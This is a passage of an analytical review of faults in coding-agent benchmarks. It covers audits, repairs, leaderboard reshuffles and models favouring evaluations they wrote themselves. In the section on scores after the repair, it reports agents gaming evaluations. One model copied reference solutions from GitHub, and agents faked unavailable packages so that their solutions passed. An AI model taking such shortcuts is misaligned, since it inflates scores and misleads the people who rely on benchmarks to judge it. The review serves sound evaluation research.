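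Passing that audit was fairly weak evidence that a task was sound. Two new audits in the last round flagged 200 tasks, at least about 170 of which must have passed the earlier audit. In one new audit, a model compared each description with the tests and the reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its flags. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. This audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that were not among those 161.

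Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, each in a programming language they use professionally. For every claim, they recorded whether it held and cited the line that showed it. Of the 200 flagged tasks, the team eventually repaired 68, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged. A final pass over the whole set led to repairs in another 323 tasks that neither audit had flagged. Over all rounds, the team repaired or removed 480 tasks, which left 642:

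| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or container decides the score, whatever the agent's code does | 228 | 19 | 247 |
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Description leaks part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | 15 |
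| Other | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 89 | 480 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the original set, but that isn't the share of tasks that were faulty. Many of the grading changes only limited a test run to the relevant files and may never have affected a score. Excluding the grading and "other" rows leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the set. This is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, though the two teams may not have chosen the same tasks.

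Some of the grading faults caused wrong scores. In 44 runs, the agent edited a data file that the hidden tests also change, and the grader then failed to install the tests. In 16 of the discarded tasks, the list of required tests named a whole file, so one unrelated, unstable test could cause a correct solution to fail.

The 404 hours average about two per flagged task. They seem to cover only time spent judging flags, so the total human effort was probably larger. The final pass led to 94 of the 141 corrections for missing requirements, and flags from the two audits led to the other 47. Agents may have met many of the missing requirements anyway, by inference or from memory, which would explain why so few had shown up as failures.

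### When a model reports a leak

The models' reports of leaks were much less reliable than their other reports. The engineers upheld 22 of the 48 leak reports (46%) and rejected the other 26. They upheld reports of all other kinds in about 120 of 139 tasks (86%).

These figures are approximate because the outcomes that Dan and colleagues list add up to 187 tasks instead of 200. If the missing 13 were all leak flags, the share of leak flags that held up could be anywhere from 36% to 57%.

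If a pipeline had acted on every leak flag without human review, it would have cut text from 48 descriptions, including 26 in which the engineers saw no leak. Some of that text was probably a requirement that agents needed, so cutting it would have left sound tasks underspecified. The engineers may also have been wrong about some flags.

### Change the description, keep the tests

When a description and a test disagree, someone repairing the benchmark could change either one. Dan and colleagues changed the descriptions and left the tests unchanged, except for one added assertion. They argue that loosening a test to fit a description changes what the benchmark measures. Leaving the tests alone also removes the temptation to make the two agree by deleting whatever is difficult.

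Engineers also could not rewrite a correct description to match a wrong test. In one task, the description says that a function takes an `Element`, a single part of a web page, but the test passes it a whole `Document`. The team discarded the task because the test was wrong.

In the calendar example, the engineers could fix the missing error for "5x" by adding a sentence to the task description. They would probably have to discard the version whose test imports `_split_pairs`, because naming the helper would reveal how the maintainer organised the fix. They would also discard the version that tests only "1h30m", because they didn't write new tests.

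The rule therefore discards some tasks that could be repaired when their tests are weak. One discarded task asks for a new cache in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its tests cover only the error cases, so an agent would pass with a read function that always reports failure and a write function that does nothing. A couple of extra tests might have saved the task. InfraDev's method of adding tests would keep tasks like this, but someone would then have to check the new tests.

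### Solving the task from the text alone

An engineer who corrects a description has already read the tests, so they can easily miss what the description still leaves out. The team therefore gave each corrected description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. The second engineer wrote code from the description, and the team released the correction only if that code passed the hidden tests.

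A pass shows that the description was enough for one competent programmer, but not that every correct solution would pass. Suppose the calendar description says that an unknown unit raises an error but doesn't specify the type, and the test accepts only one. If 70% of programmers would choose that type, a single blind re-implementation will miss the fault 70% of the time. Eight independent attempts would all miss it only about 6% of the time, but eight engineers per task would cost far too much.

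### Scores after the repair

Before the team cut off network access, one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, so its passes on the other 114, almost a third, apparently depended on copying.

Dan and colleagues report a similar result for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a rival repair. When its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes.

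With the network closed, some agents faked software packages they couldn't download. The old grader ran in the agent's own container, so solutions that relied on these fakes passed even though the fakes weren't in the submitted patch. The V2 grader applies the patch to a fresh container, where these solutions fail.

Here are the resolved rates of six of the 11 systems tested, on the full set and on a harder subset of 51 tasks:

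| Model | All 642 tasks | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 fails only four tasks, and every task has been solved by at least one system. Overly strict tests and missing requirements should therefore be rare by now, unless the models memorized the fixes, which were public before the models were released. The high scores are not evidence against weak tests or leaks.

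The hard subset consists of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. The final pass changed the descriptions of 39 of these tasks after the team had selected them, so some may have seemed hard partly because their original descriptions left out information.

### Agents check, authors inspect

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) left much more of the checking to agents. In each of its 17 tasks, the agent being tested starts with an empty folder and has to rebuild a real open-source project under an invented name, given a list of requirements and a description of the interface. Models write the requirements and the description from the project's code, documentation and tests, and they also write the hidden tests.

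Each task then goes through rounds of solving and review. An agent attempts the task under the same conditions as an evaluated agent. The review checks that all the tests ran, that the description states everything the tests check and that the environment contains no copy of the original project. It also runs the tests on deliberately broken versions of the passing program, an empty folder and forbidden shortcuts, all of which the tests must reject. If the review finds a fault, the pipeline corrects it and starts another round.

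Of the first 11 tasks, one needed a single round, four needed two, five needed three and one needed four. In one case, the tests accepted a program that broke an explicit rule against input and output. In another, the installed programming tools included a copy of the project the agent was supposed to rebuild.

After the last round, the authors inspect each task for one to two hours. That is manageable for 17 tasks, but inspecting the 32,079 issue-linked tasks in SWE-rebench V2 at the same rate would take one person 16 to 32 years of full-time work.

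Yang and colleagues don't report what they found during these inspections. If they found no faults in tasks that had just had a clean round, the inspection may be unnecessary, but if they kept finding faults, the agents' review isn't yet good enough to replace it.

None of the 18 configurations solved one task involving navigation software, although the best attempt passed 316 of the 320 tests. The remaining four tests may be hard or unfair, and it could take someone who knows the field to tell which.

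### Repairs written and tested by models

Models also wrote the repairs in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a November 2026 study in which Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training set built from GitHub issues. Models from two families read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that a correct fix might fail. Agents then had to write such a fix and run the tests on it. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable solution.

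Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing requirements to the descriptions. With one exception, the tests were left unchanged, as in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Two models checked each repair for leaks, and the repaired task then went through the whole audit again. Only 184 of the 588 tasks sent for repair passed. The audit's model calls cost at least $1.30 per task.

For some repaired tasks, a separate run of Claude Opus 5.5 also attempted a solution without seeing the tests, and the team removed two tasks as a result. The same model had written the repairs, so a repair and its attempted solution could easily rest on the same assumption.

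A much weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task eight times. On 154 repaired tasks, it succeeded an average of 2.1 more times out of eight than with the original descriptions. When the team retested 92 unchanged tasks, the average stayed the same, so the improvement on the repaired tasks was very unlikely to be chance.

One of these tasks comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The test required an error message with specific wording that the issue didn't give. After the repair added that wording, Qwen3.5-9B went from no successes to seven out of eight.

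It made exactly the same jump in success rate on a task from DVC, a tool for managing data. The test called the function `DvcTree.open`, so the repair had to name it, which also told the agent where to put the fix. A higher success rate therefore doesn't show whether a repair supplied a missing requirement or gave the agent a hint.

People did relatively little work in this study. Two authors labelled 105 items without AI assistance. On 33 of the 45 flagged assertions (73%, with a 95% interval of 59–84%), both agreed with the audit that neither the description nor the project's code settled what the test required. The labelling checked the audit's verdicts, but not whether the repaired descriptions contained leaks.

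Zhang and colleagues intend the set for training, not evaluation. Models trained on the audited tasks outscored models trained on the original tasks by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks, so an audit with this little human work may be good enough for training. But only 42 of the 512 audited training tasks had a repaired description, so this is mainly evidence for removing bad tasks.

### A person's attempt and a model's attempt

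Once a person has attempted a task, they know the answer, so a second attempt can't show how much a better description would have helped them. A model starts afresh each time, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the old and new descriptions of the same task. Repeated attempts also reveal tests that accept some reasonable solutions and reject others. A model can also work with the same tools and restrictions as the evaluated agents, so it may run into a missing library that an engineer with a different setup would not.

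However, a person's success is better evidence than a model's that the description is complete, because an engineer is unlikely to have memorised the fix to an obscure bug or to fill gaps in the description the same way as the model that wrote it.

A person's failure is also easier to interpret than a model's, because an engineer can explain which sentence in the task description misled them. When a small model like Qwen3.5-9B fails, it may lack the skill, and the explanation it gives may not be the real one. Stronger models reduce this problem but are more likely to have memorized the solution.

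It therefore makes sense to start with many model attempts, ideally by models that had no part in writing the task. People can then review the tasks where the attempts had different results, along with a random sample of the rest.

### Faults that weak agents never reach

Even a careful check at release can miss faults that only a strong agent would expose. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this in CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to run the code from a research paper and report one of the paper's results. The study found problems in 31 of the 45 tasks. Errors affected 15 tasks and shortcuts affected 20, including four that had both.

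When the benchmark was new, agents often failed because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software, so they rarely got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject, or to notice a shortcut. For example, one question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. A capable agent could guess it from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours, without running the paper's code.

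The same thing can happen with hidden tests. Suppose one test is unfair, and an agent has a 5% chance of getting everything else right. In four independent attempts, there is a 19% chance that the agent fails at least once solely because of the unfair test. If its chance of getting everything else right is 90%, such a failure is almost certain.

Another CORE-Bench task had passed a reasonable check, in which the developers ran the paper's code three times and got the same answer each time. Years later, several better agents gave different answers with no visible mistake in their work. The researchers ran the code twice more and found that the result varied.

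But some errors could have been found without strong agents. One question asked for the highest value on an axis and the answer key gave the lowest, which a careful reader with the plot could have caught from the start.

A second check soon after the first can also find more faults. For a companion set in other scientific fields, Nadgir and colleagues reviewed 30 candidate tasks and ended up with 24 after removals, repairs and additions. Twelve more agent runs then exposed problems that led them to remove five more tasks and regrade another. Human work continues after release because better agents will expose new faults. Nadgir and colleagues plan to keep updating both sets, and Dan and colleagues recommend releasing numbered versions.

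### Should people write the tasks?

OpenAI responded to its audit of SWE-Bench Pro by calling for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models. It argues that material written for people working together often doesn't form a self-contained task. Developers who write a task for an evaluation can make its parts consistent from the start and check quality throughout.

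Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) takes a similar approach. It builds on an earlier version in which open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would accept code. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The best model's overall score is 45.5%.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, expect task production to become fully automatic as agents improve, or as developers use stronger and more expensive agents for the review. OpenAI reports that better models have made faults easier to find, which partly supports this view.

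OpenAI proposes that people write both the task descriptions and the tests specifically for a benchmark. SWE-Bench Pro's record doesn't refute this proposal, because people wrote its descriptions but most of its tests came from old pull requests. OpenAI's approach should prevent many mismatches between descriptions and tests, though a developer who writes both can still forget to state an assumption.

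I think it is too early to fully automate evaluations. Models can show far more cheaply than people that a test rejects a particular solution. They are much less reliable at deciding whether a description reveals too much, and the leak flags in SWE-Bench Pro were wrong about half the time. A stronger model may do better, but its developers would need to measure that.

People can estimate how many faulty tasks the agents let through by inspecting a random sample of the tasks they approved. Zero2Repo has only 17 finished tasks, which is too few for a convincing test. Even if those tasks were a random sample of the pipeline's output and people had found no faults in any of them, the true fault rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). To bring that limit below 1%, people would have to inspect 299 tasks and find no faults, which would take about 300 to 600 hours at one to two hours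 per task.

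## How do faulty or self-written tasks change scores and rankings?

Faulty tasks count towards a model's resolved rate just as sound ones do. If the faults affect every model in the same way, they distort the scores but don't change the ranking. The ranking can change if the faults help some models more than others, and a model that helped write the tasks may be one of the models they help more.

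### A simple model of the score

Suppose every agent passes the tasks with solution leaks, and no agent passes the unfair ones, whose tests are too strict or whose descriptions leave something out. On all other tasks, each agent passes at its true rate. Then:

observed score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share − unfair share) × true score

If 5% of the tasks leak and every agent passes them, and another 10% are unfair and every agent fails them, an agent with a true score of 60% scores 56%, and one with a true score of 90% scores 81.5%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.5, and no agent can score above 90%. The two effects cancel out for an agent with a true score of one third, while weaker agents score too high and stronger ones too low.

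Under these assumptions a better agent always stays ahead, although chance can more easily hide a lead that has shrunk. In practice, one agent may search the Git history while another doesn't, or one may remember the exact wording of an error message. Here is how that could reverse the order of two agents on the same benchmark:

| Tasks | Share of the benchmark | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
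|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 85% | 70% | 66% |
| Leaked | 5% | 70% (ignores the leaks) | 100% |
| Unfair | 10% | 0% | 50% (remembers the original fix) |
| Observed score | | 63.0% | 66.1% |

B scores four points lower on the sound tasks but three points higher overall. Faulty tasks can't add more to a lead than their share of the benchmark, so if 15% of tasks are faulty, a model that leads by more than 15 points must also be ahead on the sound tasks, but leading models are rarely that far apart.

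Sealing the containers also reversed the ranking of two models in Cursor's experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 scored about three points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in the open containers and more than four points lower in the sealed ones.

A faulty grader can have the same effect. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026) concerns repairs to circuit designs written as code. GPT-5.5 attempted 79 cases twice, first with only a tool's error report and then with the specification added. A grader that compared the circuits' outputs from the first clock cycle passed 60 repairs made without the specification and 51 made with it, so adding the specification seemed to make the results worse. When the grader skipped that cycle, the counts were 72 and 78. The original grader had rejected 39 repairs that a formal proof showed to be correct, and 27 of those came from the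 attempts with the specification. The experiment compares two prompts for one model, but a faulty grader could distort a comparison of two models just as much.

### Scores after removing the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged. Average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. For example, a Sonar agent running Claude Opus 4.5 went from 79.2% to 90.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The filter also removed tasks with only minor faults, which a skilled developer could work around. Removing only the tasks with major faults raised SWE-bench Verified scores by about five points.

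The rounded scores imply that the broader filter removed roughly 100 of the 500 tasks, and that Sonar's agent had passed about a third of those removed. In the simple model, it would have passed no unfair tasks. Either some of the flagged tasks were fair enough to solve, or the agent guessed or remembered what the tests required.

A higher average doesn't prove that the old scores were too low, because removing any group of difficult tasks would raise it. The auditor had also read the agents' failed attempts, which could have made it more likely to fault the tasks they failed. When Wang and colleagues checked for this, they found that on most benchmarks the auditor flagged about as many passed tasks with the attempts as without them, or more. This suggests the auditor wasn't simply flagging whatever the agents failed, though a milder bias is still possible.

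The top three submissions on SWE-bench Verified kept their places under both filters. Further down, the result depends on which filter one chooses:

| Submission | Original | Without major and minor faults | Without major faults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5th (76.8%) | 13th (87.5%) | 7th (81.3%) |
| Warp | 11th (75.6%) | 4th (88.3%) | 15th (79.7%) |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15th (74.8%) | 7th (88.0%) | 14th (80.0%) |

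Warp rises seven places under one filter and falls four under the other. The scores are so close that small changes can move a submission several places. After the broader filter, fourth and fifteenth place are 0.8 points apart, or about three tasks. If two submissions got different results on a fifth of the tasks, removing 100 of the 500 at random would typically change the gap between them by about one point. Most of the reshuffling could therefore be chance, which could be tested by removing the same number of tasks at random.

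The differences on Terminal-Bench 2 are larger. ForgeCode with GPT-5.4 originally led Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex by 4.5 points, but trailed it by two points after the broader filter. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so chance also plays a bigger part. But ForgeCode appears in the new top 15 with models from three different companies, and gains less than eight points with each. Ten of the other twelve submissions gain more than ten points. ForgeCode must have done unusually well on the flagged tasks. It may steer models towards the choices that the tests expect, or it may just be better at difficult tasks that the auditor wrongly flagged.

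Wang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate a score by selectively excluding tasks from a published list of flagged ones. To guard against this, they state the exclusion rule behind each score they recalculated, and they recommend publishing such scores alongside the original ones.

### Changing the tests instead

Aggarwal and Hu regraded failed patches in SWE-bench Verified with looser tests. They kept every task, which avoids the problem of discarding hard ones. If every patch that passed the looser tests counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or nine percentage points, and 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places. When they used the same procedure to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, submissions gained only two to six tasks.

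The gains are an upper bound, since some of the newly accepted patches are wrong. But they differ between submissions by up to 27 tasks, while only 22 tasks separate first and fifteenth place in the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used. A moderate difference in how often strict tests reject each submission's correct patches is therefore enough to reorder them.

Correcting weak tests, by contrast, lowers scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests of the same benchmark. Among patches from the top 30 submissions, the stronger tests rejected about 20% of those the original tests had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. At that rate, a submission that scores 75% would lose about 15 points. An uncorrected score may therefore be roughly right only because the errors from overly strict and weak tests partly offset each other, though probably not equally for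 every submission.

Rankings can also stay the same after large corrections, as the order of four leading models did when ProgramBench's tests became stricter. But four models have far fewer close scores among them than 30 submissions do, so an unchanged order is weaker evidence about the quality of the original tests than it might seem.

### Does a model do better on questions it wrote?

In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote questions in mathematics and language understanding, along with the answer key, and all seven then answered every set. Some sets were harder than others, so the researchers divided each model's accuracy on each set by the average accuracy of all seven. They defined self-bias as this ratio on a model's own questions minus its ratio on a human-written benchmark.

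The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the models averaged 60% on a set, the model that wrote the set would have an advantage of about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding. The figures for single models are less reliable than the averages because some models had apparently seen the human-written questions during training, which distorts the comparison.

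Yuan and colleagues then separated three possible causes:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the answer key | Human questions, with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini in place of people | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | Human questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |

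Mistakes in the answer key matter most because the model that wrote the key tends to repeat them when it answers. o3-mini marked about 12% of the models' keys for the mathematics questions as wrong. In the score model, a question with a wrong key is unfair to every model except one that makes the same mistake.

Translation gives a different kind of evidence. For Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated all the texts into English. The measure of bias is how much better a model ranks on its own test than on the other two models' tests, in places out of three:

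| Who writes and who grades | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the texts, an independent program grades | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The model writes the texts and grades the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model did both jobs, it ranked itself first on average. The effects are smaller in the row with the independent grader, which is closer to a coding evaluation, where a program runs the tests.

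Xu and colleagues trace much of the bias to repetitive writing in languages the models know poorly. Gemini, for example, repeated itself badly in 22.3% of the Bemba and Aymara texts. Models also translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias. When the models wrote English texts to translate into Bemba and Aymara, the bias was small and inconsistent. In another experiment with chat prompts, it was close to zero in English and Korean for two of the models, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high.

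Models write common programming languages fluently, so bias from repetitive writing may be small in coding tasks, and perhaps larger in rare languages. Mistakes in the tests' expected answers are a greater concern. If a model writes a test that wrongly expects a value with an unknown unit, such as "5x", to count as zero, the same model may well return zero when it attempts the task, and pass.

### The evidence from programming

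Neither study tested coding agents, and there seems to be no published experiment that measures whether an agent gains from having written its own evaluation. AutoCodeBench comes closest, although its problems need only a single piece of code as the answer. DeepSeek models did all the work in that pipeline, and Chou and colleagues tracked five models on 3,600 problems as they filtered them:

| Model | Before filtering | After removing easy problems | After DeepSeek-R1's quality check |
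|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained the most from its own quality check, at 7.5 points, but Gemini gained almost as much, at 7.0. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the problems, gained less than either Gemini or o3. The ranking changed once, when o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3 after the first filter. Chou and colleagues conclude that the pipeline may favour DeepSeek models, but only minimally.

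That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. DeepSeek-V3 had already written the problems and tests before the first column, so all three columns include any advantage from authorship. Measuring that advantage would require a comparison with similar problems by another author, as Yuan and colleagues did with human-written questions.

Studies disagree about whether models favour their own code when judging it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), four of the five most reliable judges didn't overrate their own functions relative to other models', and GPT-4 did so only negligibly. But the three OpenAI models that reviewed code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were far more lenient towards their own wrong code. In both cases the models judged existing code, so neither result shows what happens when a model writes the tests.

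### Blind spots shared by test writer and solver

A model can also benefit when the tests it writes leave out certain cases. Suppose each of 100 tasks involves one unusual case, like "1d6h" in the calendar example. Models A and B each write code that doesn't handle the case in 30 tasks, so both have a true score of 70%. Model A also writes the tests, and its tests for 30 of the tasks leave out the unusual case.

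If the cases A forgets in its tests were unrelated to those it forgets in its code, about nine of its 30 wrong solutions would pass, the same as for B. But if A tends to forget the same cases in both, 24 might pass. A would then score 94% and B 79%, even though every test is correct and every description complete. B also gets no credit for handling cases that A forgot to test.

It is unclear how closely a model's omissions in tests match its omissions in code. Comparing the tests and programs that models wrote from the same specifications in TestSuiteBench could help answer this. Omissions in model-written tests were common in that study and in *SpecGuardBench* (2026), where four coding agents scored only 45–63% for how faithfully their checking programs followed a written specification.

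### When a solver decides which tasks stay

Many pipelines have a model attempt each task before release. A success is evidence that the task is solvable, so it is tempting to discard whatever the model fails. Take two models that each solve 60 of 100 sound tasks, 40 of them in common. Each then solves 20 that the other doesn't, and neither solves the last 20. Different filters give very different results:

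| Filter | Tasks left | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Drop every task A fails | 60 | 100% | 67% |
| Drop every task A solves | 40 | 0% | 50% |
| Drop every task both fail | 80 | 75% | 75% |
| Drop every task both solve | 60 | 33% | 33% |

The two models are equally good, but a filter based on A's results puts one of them at least 33 points ahead. Such a filter would shift the scores of models closely related to A in the same direction as A's. One that also solves 60 tasks, 55 of them in common with A, would score 92% after the first of these filters.

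Filtering tasks with both models treats A and B equally but can still be unfair to other models. Suppose a third model, C, also solves 60 of the 100 tasks, including ten that both A and B fail. If every task that both A and B fail is dropped, C would score 62.5% (50 of 80), while A and B would each score 75%.

Real filters are usually less extreme. Chou and colleagues removed a problem as too easy only if a small DeepSeek model solved it in all ten attempts. They chose a DeepSeek model to counteract any advantage other DeepSeek models had from writing the problems. The filter lowered the scores of the two larger DeepSeek models by 20.2 and 21.4 points, compared with 18.3 for o3 and 19.8 for Gemini. DeepSeek's larger drops were expected, but Qwen's model lost even more, probably because weaker models get more of their score from easy problems.

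A shorter version of the benchmark uses the pooled results of all the tested models to select problems. It excludes problems with fewer than two successes and keeps those with the fewest successes among the rest. This filter widened the gaps between models without changing the order at the top much. Claude Opus 4's lead over the small model Qwen3-8B grew from 23.9 points to 35.6. Absolute scores and gaps on the shorter version partly reflect the filter, so they can't be compared with those on the full set.

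It is safer to use failed attempts only to decide which tasks to inspect, and to remove a task only when someone can identify a specific fault in it. These attempts should preferably come from models that the benchmark will not compare. Otherwise, the developer can publish the scores from before and after filtering to show which models gained.

### Would a mix of model families help?

Combining questions written by several models works well against self-bias. Yuan and colleagues first had the models share ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and reconsider their answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, this only lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the models' questions in equal parts then cut it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the sets that agreed best with the combined results brought it to 0.014. The correlation between the models'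 scores on the generated questions and on the human-written ones rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

When models wrote equal shares of the questions, self-bias was 0.031 with three models and 0.008 with seven. Most of the drop is dilution, because each model wrote a seventh of the questions it answered instead of a third.

But most of the mistakes remained. When the models reconsidered their answer keys, the share that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A set of coding tasks written by several models could likewise favor none of them much over the others and still contain many wrong tests. It could also put other models at a disadvantage. If three companies' models each write a third of the tasks, a fourth company's model lacks the small advantage that each of them has on its own third.

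Mixing model families also does little about blind spots that all families share. In TestSuiteBench, the combined tests of three families caught only slightly more faults than the best model's tests alone. FeatureLoop uses different families to write the tests and the reference solution, which can expose disagreements between the two. However, an evaluated agent may still belong to the same family as the test writer.

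Developers who mix tasks written by different models could measure the remaining favouritism with almost no extra work by reporting scores separately for each author's tasks. Suppose model A beats model B by 70% to 62% on the tasks that A wrote, and they tie at 60% on the tasks that B wrote. If neither model gained from having written the tasks, the gap should be about the same on both sets, provided that the tasks are otherwise similar. The eight-point difference between the gaps would estimate A's advantage on its own tasks plus B's advantage on its own. With 200 tasks per author, the standard error of this estimate would be about five points if the models got different results on a quarter of the tasks, so a small benchmark could detect only a large advantage.
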